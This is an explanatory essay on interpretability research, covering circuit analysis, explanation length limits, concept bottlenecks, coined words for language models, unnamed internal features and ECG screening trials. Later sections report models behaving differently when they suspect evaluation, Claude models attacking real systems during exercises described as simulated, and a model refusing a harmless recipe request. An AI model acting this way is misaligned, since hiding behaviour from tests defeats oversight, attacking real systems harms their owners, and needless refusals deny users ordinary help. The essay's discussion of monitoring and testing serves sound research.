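For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every hand has made a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would barely outscore some wrong ones. At frequency 14, the hand for 25 is one mark away from the hand for 17, the right answer to 40 + 90, and the cosine for 25 is 0.998. At frequency 35, the two hands point in almost opposite directions. The table shows the scores for 40 + 90 if every frequency counts equally.

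| Possible answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, which tie. Several waves may nearly align at a wrong answer, but all five align only at 17.

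### How complete is the account?

Nanda and colleagues tested their account by changing the network. They replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with the corresponding formulas from their account. The network's loss, a measure of error that also reflects its confidence, rose by only 3%, and its accuracy did not change. When they deleted everything except the five frequencies from the output scores, the loss fell by 70%. Deleting the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of those frequencies made the network worse than uniform guessing.

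This is strong evidence that the network adds by combining waves. But if deleting everything else improves the network, an explanation that includes only the waves describes a slightly better network than the real one. The waves explained 95% of the variance in the output scores, and a single frequency did not fit the other 79 neurons as well.

Later researchers disagreed about how much this explained. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) called the algorithm "completely understandable", while *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) described fully understanding how transformers do modular addition as still a challenge, particularly in theory. The explanation also does not apply unchanged to every network that can do the task. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies had found that simpler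 one-layer networks use every available frequency (56 in this case) and that different training settings can produce different circuits.

Multiplication looked much harder to explain. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use all the frequencies at once, which suggested that they had no simple method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that researchers had been using a transform suited to addition. With one suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies stood out, and the method was clear. The network treats each number as a power of some base and adds the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The same networks became easier to explain once researchers found a better way to describe them, so a failure to find a short explanation is weak evidence that none exists.

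However, modular arithmetic, unlike recognising a cat, has an exact rule that mathematicians already knew. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain a single circuit, and they point out that larger networks use more circuits for much harder tasks. Their result refutes the general step in Ilyas and colleagues' argument, but it does not show that the non-robust features of real photographs have such a short explanation.

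### What precision costs

The toy classifier can be explained in one sentence by saying that it adds up 1,000 weak pixels with the right signs, but this leaves out which sign each pixel has. If someone chose the signs at random, no rule summarises them, so an exact explanation has to list essentially all 1,000. A shorter explanation could list some of the signs and ignore the other pixels.

| Signs listed | Pictures on which the explanation gives the classifier's answer |
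|---|---|
| 10 | 62% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 250 | 94% |
| 500 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The second half of the list raises agreement by about one percentage point. If the signs alternated from one pixel to the next, one sentence could specify them all. Whether an explanation can be both short and exact depends less on the number of pixels than on whether the weights follow a pattern that someone can state.

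In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) concludes that the hope of complete transparency is almost certainly in vain, both because explanations have to leave things out and because of problems about how words get their meaning. An explanation that left nothing out would be like the map in Jorge Luis Borges's story, which was as large as the empire it showed and which later generations found useless. Demichelis also quotes the inventors of LIME, a popular explanation method, who wrote that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model.

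That is probably true of large networks, but an explanation, like a map, can leave out most of the detail and still be accurate enough to use. The practical question is whether an explanation precise enough for its purpose is also short enough to follow.

### A theorem about short explanations

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, makes the trade-off exact with algorithmic information theory, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. This length is called its Kolmogorov complexity. An explanation, for Rao, is any function that approximates the model's outputs and is simple enough for people to interpret. For a model f, two quantities describe the trade-off:

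- **ε(k)** is the smallest error that any explanation of at most k bits can achieve.
- **κ(δ)** is the smallest number of bits that keeps the error at or below δ.

Allowing a longer explanation can never raise ε, and tolerating more error can never raise κ. Rao proves that κ(0) = K(f), where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes the model. An explanation that matches the model on every input must therefore be at least as long as that program. If a shorter one existed, it would itself be a program that computes the model, which would contradict the definition of K(f).

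One of the result's two assumptions is that an explanation only has to match outputs. If the network that adds modulo 113 answers every pair correctly, then "add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more" is a perfect explanation of its answers. This explanation meets the standard that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness, but it does not describe the waves or any other steps inside the network. Matching the exact score that the network gives to every wrong answer would probably take a far longer program, because the scores contain irregularities that the waves do not explain.

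The other assumption is that short programs are understandable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original document but not easier to understand. A long explanation can also be easy to use if people need only one part of it at a time, as with a dictionary.

An explanation shorter than K(f) must be wrong on at least one input, but that could be a single picture that nobody will ever take. Rao concludes that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error all at once. This follows only if one mistake on one possible input counts as more than negligible. For regulators, the average error on the cases a system will actually meet is often more relevant, and the theorem does not show that this must be large. Rao also proves that explaining a model near one input is never harder than explaining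 it everywhere. A patient who wants to know about one scan may therefore need a much shorter explanation than an engineer checking the whole system.

Nobody can use the theorem to calculate how long an explanation of a given network must be, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. A network's file size gives only an upper limit on its complexity.

### Predicting a complicated algorithm

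Researchers can test whether short programs are easier for people to understand. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, January 2026) reports an experiment with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each person saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, with no description of how it worked. They practised with feedback, then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time.

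The researchers expected people to do well only if an algorithm met three conditions: it used a concept that readily comes to mind, the concept formed a single idea, and people applied it in the same way as the algorithm. People's accuracy averaged 85% for the five algorithms that met all three and 54% for the others. The lowest accuracy among the five was 79.6%, and the highest among the others was 61.6%.

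An algorithm's complexity had surprisingly little effect on how well people could predict it. People could predict an algorithm that used a deep network to rank posts by toxicity, and another that used the language model GPT-4o to judge writing quality. But they did little better than chance with some algorithms that a programmer could write in a line or two, such as one that ranked posts by the share of commas in their punctuation. Commas are easy to see, but few people think to count them. This is direct evidence against using a program's length to measure how well people will understand it.

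The comparison is not entirely fair. Five of the unpredictable algorithms had random noise added, so nobody could have predicted them perfectly. People also had to discover each rule themselves, and a sentence about commas would probably have helped them a great deal. The experiment therefore tested whether people can find a pattern rather than whether they can understand an explanation of it.

Prediction can also succeed without a correct idea of the algorithm. Of all participants, 8% were right at least 80% of the time, though their description of the rule had little or nothing to do with the real one. Some cues are correlated, so a person who watches the number of views can do well at predicting an algorithm that ranks by likes. Similarly, someone who expects an image network to label cats "cat" will usually be right about ordinary photographs while knowing nothing about the network's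 non-robust features. That person's predictions would fail on adversarial examples, where those features determine the label.

### Same predictions, different explanations

Two networks can make equally good predictions and still have different faithful explanations. Networks that add modulo 113 can do so with five frequencies or with 56. Re Depaolini and Hasson found a similar difference among six networks for predicting authenticity ratings, whose heat maps they compared in April 2026. Two of the networks, both of a design called VGG, predicted authenticity mainly from image quality. Once the researchers removed the effect of quality, the VGG networks' predictions had almost no correlation with people's authenticity ratings (0.01 and 0.03), while those of the other four still had correlations of 0.15 to 0.24. Two of those four were no better than the VGG networks at predicting the original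 ratings.

A faithful method should therefore produce different maps for these networks. Readers could, however, mistake a map of one successful network for an explanation of what people look at, or of what any other network would use.

The maps were fairly stable when the researchers retrained a network of the same design. Maps made with Grad-CAM, a method that uses a network's internal activations, had average correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 across ten retrainings. They were this stable partly because the researchers retrained only the last few layers. Grad-CAM maps from different designs agreed only moderately. When the researchers instead made maps by hiding small squares of the picture and measuring how the prediction changed, the average correlation between designs was near zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks.

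Some of the disagreement comes from the explanation methods rather than from differences between networks. LIME divides a picture into patches, hides random selections of them, and fits a simple weighted sum to predict the network's response. For single networks, these sums explained only about 43% to 60% of the variance in the responses. When 60 networks were combined into one predictor, maps of it made with LIME had a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.6 with maps made by hiding small squares. LIME fills hidden patches with the picture's average colour, while the other method fills hidden squares with zeros, so the two methods measure responses to different changes. A map that is accurate about one kind of change can therefore be misleading about another.

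## What can interpretability researchers do about features they cannot read?

When researchers have no short, faithful explanation of a feature, they can try to keep networks from using it, give people a new word for it, or study it without deciding what it means. They can also skip explanation and test whether the network performs its task.

### Training networks to leave features out

Adversarial training is the most direct way to stop an image network from using non-robust features. It lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, though by less than it used to. In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a network that classified 87% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and 46% when an attack could change every pixel value by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached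 94% on ordinary photographs and 74% under the same limit on pixel changes, using a much larger network and many computer-generated training images. The best ordinary networks classify more than 99% of the unaltered photographs correctly, so the robust network is still five or six percentage points less accurate on them.

Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that more computing power would raise accuracy under attack to about 90% and no further. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacks alter a picture so much that its original label no longer fits.

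How much the lost accuracy matters depends on the task. In the artificial task that Tsipras and colleagues devised, a classifier that ignores the weak inputs is right 95% of the time instead of almost always. That might be fine for sorting holiday photographs, but if the weak inputs were an early sign of heart disease, ignoring them would defeat the purpose of the network.

Adversarial training does not remove features that are robust but that humans cannot read. Networks could still predict race from chest X-rays after heavy blurring, so training against faint pixel changes would probably leave much of that signal in place. The concepts that grandmasters missed in AlphaZero's play did not depend on faint changes either.

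It is also unclear how much easier robust networks are to understand. Adversarial training made Elimadi's toy networks store fewer features, but he leaves open whether a similar reduction would make real networks easier to interpret.

### Predicting only through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model limits a network to legible features by design. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the term in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One part of the model, g, scores a picture on concepts that people have chosen, such as the colour of a bird's wing. Another part, f, predicts the species from those scores alone:

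concepts = g(picture), prediction = f(concepts).

If g mistakes a black wing for a brown one, a user can correct the score and see how the prediction changes.

Koh and colleagues used 112 concepts to tell 200 species of bird apart. An ordinary network was right 82.5% of the time. The bottleneck model was right 80.1% of the time when they trained its two parts together and 76.0% when they trained them separately. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy in grading arthritis from knee X-rays, where the concepts included bone spurs.

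A score can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose g gives hawks a score of 0.91 for "hooked beak" and eagles a score of 0.93. A user would read both as "yes, a hooked beak", but f can separate the two birds by checking whether the score is above 0.92. It would then be relying on unnamed information that passed through the bottleneck in g's scores.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed that such leaks happen in practice. They trained a model to score pictures of digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and then used only those scores to predict whether other digits were odd or even. The predictions were clearly better than guessing, even though neither concept should help with digits such as 3 or 8.

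Rounding every score to yes or no closes most of this channel, but it also limits the model to concepts that people thought to name. The retinal studies suggest that this limit can reduce accuracy. A weighted sum of named measurements, which works much like a concept bottleneck, predicted a patient's sex less well than Poplin and colleagues' network, though they trained theirs on far more photographs.

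Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that people overestimate how much accuracy they lose by using models they can understand. On many problems, many different models predict about equally well, and the more there are, the more likely it is that people can understand at least one. Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used to predict reoffending. A list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate.

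That is a good reason to look for a simple model first. But the data in that example came as a table with named columns, and nobody can predict reoffending very well. For pictures, whose pixels have no such names, Rudin's group built networks that classify a bird by matching parts of it to parts of training photographs, so that the explanation takes the form "this looks like that". Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) found in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that invisible noise or JPEG compression could change which parts the network treated as similar. The network's similarity measure therefore still depended on features people could not see, even though they could read the explanation.

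### Inventing words

People could also learn new concepts. Hewitt and colleagues argue for new words because they see interpretability as a communication problem, in which people need names for machine concepts and ways to convey human concepts to machines. They concede that a long description in existing words might explain any concept, but a word like "house" saves people from repeating the description and can be combined with other words, as in "houseboat". A new name can also help keep researchers from assuming that a machine concept matches a human one. If they call part of a network "the sentiment neuron", they may forget that what it tracks probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

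Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers adjust only the new word's embedding until prompts containing the word produce the kind of answer they want. The model behaves exactly as before on prompts without the word.

One of the new words replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. Google's Gemma model never met these limits when the request was in ordinary English, but met them much more often with the new word. Another was a request for variety. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it strongly favoured 5 and 7, so its expected chance of hitting a random target within 100 guesses was only about 20%. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

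A third word stood for whatever Gemma rates as a good answer. The researchers trained the word on pairs of Gemma's own answers, one it had scored highly and one it had scored poorly. Gemma gave its answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 when the researchers asked for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. When asked for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often among the answers it had scored lowest, so the word revealed something about the model's preferences.

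### What the new words mean to the model

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven simple kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones. They measured

gap closed = (score with the new word − ordinary score) ÷ (score of the training answers − ordinary score).

A value of 100% means the new word makes the model's answers match the training examples. The average was 92%, but the word for long answers reached only 36%.

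The model could also describe some of the words, even though its training included no descriptions of them. It described answers of the "wrong" kind as showing "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers checked such descriptions by putting them into the prompt in place of the new word. Summaries of the model's answers to a dozen questions about each word closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 39% for the best single-word synonyms.

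Gemma offered "lack" as one synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers, though the choice made little sense to people. When the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, Gemma's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, went from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity.

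That informal test had no control with an unrelated word in the same phrase, so the phrase itself may have caused part of the effect. The phrase alone is not always enough, because "Give me a record answer" had no effect in the main tests.

Some of the other odd synonyms may be remnants of the words the researchers used to initialize the embeddings. They started the embedding for short answers from that of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for the resulting embedding included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". They started the embedding for answers that overuse the word "like" from that of "single", and Gemma offered "solitary", "lone" and "single".

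Ordinary instructions sometimes work as well as specially trained words. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained one word to get short answers from Mistral 7B and another to get answers suited to children.

| Prompt | Gap closed, short answers | Gap closed, answers for children |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in ordinary English | 94.8% | 85.7% |
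| New word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| Both new words together | 84.5% | 23.4% |

The new words did not combine well here, although easy combination is one of the main arguments for having words. Park and colleagues had trained the two words separately. Hewitt and colleagues got better combinations by training three words together on examples that included more than one kind of answer.

### Does a word that works bring understanding?

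Most of these words stand for ideas that people already had, such as brevity and flattery. They show that people can use a new word to convey a concept to a model, but provide little evidence about whether people can learn a concept from a model this way.

The most informative exception is a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Nobody can reliably recognise this property by reading. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, Gemma produced such answers 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt and 67% of the time with the new word. A person could therefore use the word to request answers with a property they could not recognise. The word closely resembles "gloobish", which Cappelen and Dever's imaginary users apply correctly by watching a red light.

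Hewitt and colleagues state that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, and they expect new words to help most with ideas just beyond what people already know. A fair test of understanding would show people examples of what a word does, then see whether they could predict its effect on new prompts or pick out the answers it had produced. Pathologists passed a similar test with tumour cells beside fat, but the studies of new words tested only models.

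### Studying a feature without naming it

Researchers can also postpone the question of meaning. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish designating a representation, which means specifying where it is and how to find it again, from interpreting it. They propose looking for internal structures that meet three criteria:

1. Researchers can find the same structure again across a defined set of contexts.
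2. Changing the structure changes the model's computation or behaviour.
3. Descriptions of the structure in human terms remain weak or unstable, while the structure itself stays the same.

Researchers could test for an effect by strengthening the structure or replacing it with a sensible reference value. They would compare the result with the effects of equally large changes in random directions, because any large enough change disrupts a network. The measured effect could be one that means nothing to people, such as a change in how often the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter "a".

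When researchers test many structures for many effects, some will seem connected by chance. If a dictionary had 16,000 features and none of them affected the outcome, a test with the usual 5% threshold would still flag about 800. Pierucci and colleagues therefore recommend finding candidates in one dataset and testing them in another. They also suggest reporting a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the results are if the structure has a specific effect than if any disturbance would have the same effect.

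They report no experiments, and their examples, such as "echoid" and "mycelioid", are hypothetical. Other researchers have tested parts of the programme, mostly on features that already have labels. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that researchers usually find features by checking which ones are active when a behaviour occurs, but then use those features to change the behaviour. A feature that ranks highly in the search can have less effect when researchers change it. The paper also offers a way to screen candidates that takes little computation. In its example, one backward pass through a network, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, closely predicted the effects of changing features.

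An effect may also vary between contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that strengthening a feature can push some outputs opposite to the intended direction. The paper separates features whose effects follow a reusable pattern from those whose effects are scattered. A scattered effect would barely meet the second criterion, even if the feature was easy to find.

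The third criterion is the hardest to apply, because a feature's labels may be bad only because the method was bad. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency until researchers tried a better transform. A direction that mixed two ordinary features, such as French text and legal text, would also get unstable labels, even though both features are familiar. AlphaZero's concept vectors are perhaps the closest candidates, since they recur in new positions and nobody has described them well. But grandmasters improved after studying the solutions, so people may be able to grasp those concepts.

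Researchers could use a feature for monitoring even if they cannot say what it represents. Pierucci and colleagues describe incidents, investigated by Anthropic in 2026, in which Claude models reached real computer systems during what they had been told were simulated hacking exercises. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Yet making it clearer that the systems were real did not reliably stop the attacks, and Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone. Pierucci and colleagues do not claim that an alien concept was involved. But if some internal signal reliably preceded such attacks, a monitor could halt the model whenever the signal appeared, whatever it represented. However, nobody would know in which new situations the signal might be absent or mean something else.

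### Reading a weak heart from its electrical trace

A hospital can also use a feature that humans cannot read, without explaining it, provided that someone has tested what happens to patients. The best example comes from the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors usually cannot tell from an ECG how well the heart pumps, so they use an ultrasound scan to measure the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the main pumping chamber that leaves it with each beat. A low ejection fraction (50% or less) is treatable, but doctors often miss it.

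Networks can estimate the ejection fraction from the ECG alone, using patterns that are hard for people to notice. Yao and colleagues tested one such network in the EAGLE trial, described in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021). They randomly split 120 US primary care teams into two groups. The network read the ECGs of 22,641 adults with no history of heart failure, but only one group of teams saw its results. If the network flagged a patient in that group, the doctor received an email suggesting an ultrasound scan. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* adds that the report of the network's results included a brief description of the algorithm, and that doctors who neither ordered a scan nor gave a reason received further emails.

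*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial of a different network, with 13,631 patients in a Taiwanese hospital who were not under the care of a heart specialist. The networks flagged about 6% of patients in EAGLE and 9% in Taiwan.

| | EAGLE: doctors saw results | EAGLE: usual care | Taiwan: doctors saw results | Taiwan: usual care |
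|---|---|---|---|---|
| New diagnoses, all patients | 2.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| New diagnoses, flagged patients | 19.5% | 14.5% | 13.0% | 8.9% |
| Ultrasound scans, all patients | 19.2% | 18.2% | 17.1% | 17.3% |
| Ultrasound scans, flagged patients | 49.6% | 38.1% | 36.7% | 42.5% |

EAGLE counted diagnoses within 90 days, and the Taiwanese trial within 30.

The usual-care groups are good evidence that the networks had found a real signal. In EAGLE, doctors who never saw the network's results diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 14.5% of the patients it had flagged. The other figures imply a rate of about 0.8% among those it had not flagged. The emails could not have caused this difference, because these doctors received none.

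Doctors seem to have made the extra diagnoses in different ways in the two trials. In EAGLE, about 39% of the flagged patients who had a scan received the diagnosis when doctors saw the results, compared with about 38% under usual care, so most of the gain must have come from scanning more of the flagged patients. In Taiwan, doctors who saw the results scanned fewer flagged patients, but 34.2% of those scans found a low ejection fraction, compared with 20.2% under usual care. These doctors also consulted heart specialists about 29.3% of flagged patients, compared with 23.5% under usual care. The specialists may have been better at choosing whom to scan, but Tsai and colleagues decided to analyze consultations only after seeing the data.

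A third trial tested an AI-equipped digital stethoscope, together with ECG readings, on 1,195 women in Nigeria who were pregnant or had recently given birth. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* reports that this screening doubled detection of pregnancy-related heart muscle disease. But every woman in the AI group had an ultrasound scan at the start, as the protocol required. The scans alone would find more disease, so the trial cannot show how much the AI contributed.

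### Diagnoses are not yet better health

*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined the three trials. AI screening raised the number of new diagnoses by 36% (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%). Doctors would have to screen about 204 people to find one extra case. The paper's text rates the certainty of this result as high. Its summary table rates it as low because the doctors knew which group they were in and the trials differed in their methods and definitions, and this low rating is easier to defend.

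None of this establishes that patients live longer or feel better. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither EAGLE nor the Taiwanese trial was designed to show such benefits. In Taiwan, 4.3% of patients died within 30 days when doctors saw the results and 4.5% when they did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. Thirty days is also too short for most heart treatments to show a benefit. Ahmed and colleagues add that some of the extra diagnoses might be mild cases that would never have caused harm. Results from two more trials are not yet available.

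A trial also does not show which cue the network uses. If the network relied on something about the local ECG machines, it could pass a trial in that hospital and fail after the hospital replaced the machines. Two of the three trials used networks based on work at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, so the results may not hold for other developers' networks. Hospitals would have to keep checking the network's results for as long as they used it.

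### When the worst outcome is rare

Trials work well for the ECG networks because the task is narrow. The network produces one kind of answer, an ultrasound scan can check it, and the outcome is common enough to measure in a trial. The usual harm from a false alarm is an unnecessary scan.

A general language model can write software, advise patients or control other programs, and its worst behaviour may be both rare and very harmful. If a system fails in none of n independent tests, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is about

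3 ÷ n.

Even if the system made no errors on a test as large as EAGLE, with 22,641 cases, it might still fail about once in 7,500 uses. At ten million uses a day, that would be more than 1,300 failures a day. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, and those tests would have to resemble real use.

Behavioral tests might not be enough for language models. An ECG network processes a trace the same way during a trial and afterwards, but a language model may behave differently when it detects a test. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned that they might be under evaluation, and more when researchers removed such reasoning. Attackers can also search for the one prompt in a billion that makes a model misbehave, which random testing would almost certainly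 miss. Looking inside the model could help in both cases, because an internal sign of a hidden rule might be present before the rule affects any answer.

### Making interpretability prove its worth

Researchers can also test interpretability methods by their outcomes. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had largely given up on reverse-engineering whole networks. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had earlier led the study of the network that adds modulo 113. The team now prefers to start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and first try simple methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning. It would use more elaborate tools only if those weren't enough.

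Earlier in 2025, the team had already tested sparse autoencoders this way. It reported that simple linear probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than probes built on a sparse autoencoder's features, especially when the requests differed from the training data. Being easier to label did not make the autoencoder's features more useful for this task.

Under the pragmatic approach, researchers can use features they do not fully understand. Anthropic suppressed internal directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognising an evaluation, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. The directions had only a rough label, but the test still gave the developers a better idea of how the model might act when it did not recognise an evaluation.

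The method is only as good as the stand-in tasks. To score a tool for finding hidden goals, for example, researchers usually train a model to have a goal they chose and can name, then check whether the tool finds it. A tool could do well on every such task and still miss a feature that no one has a name for. Tasks that score a tool on how well it predicts a model's behaviour in new situations would be better for illegible features, because a feature can improve the predictions without having a label. Researchers would still have to include the kinds of situation in which the feature matters.
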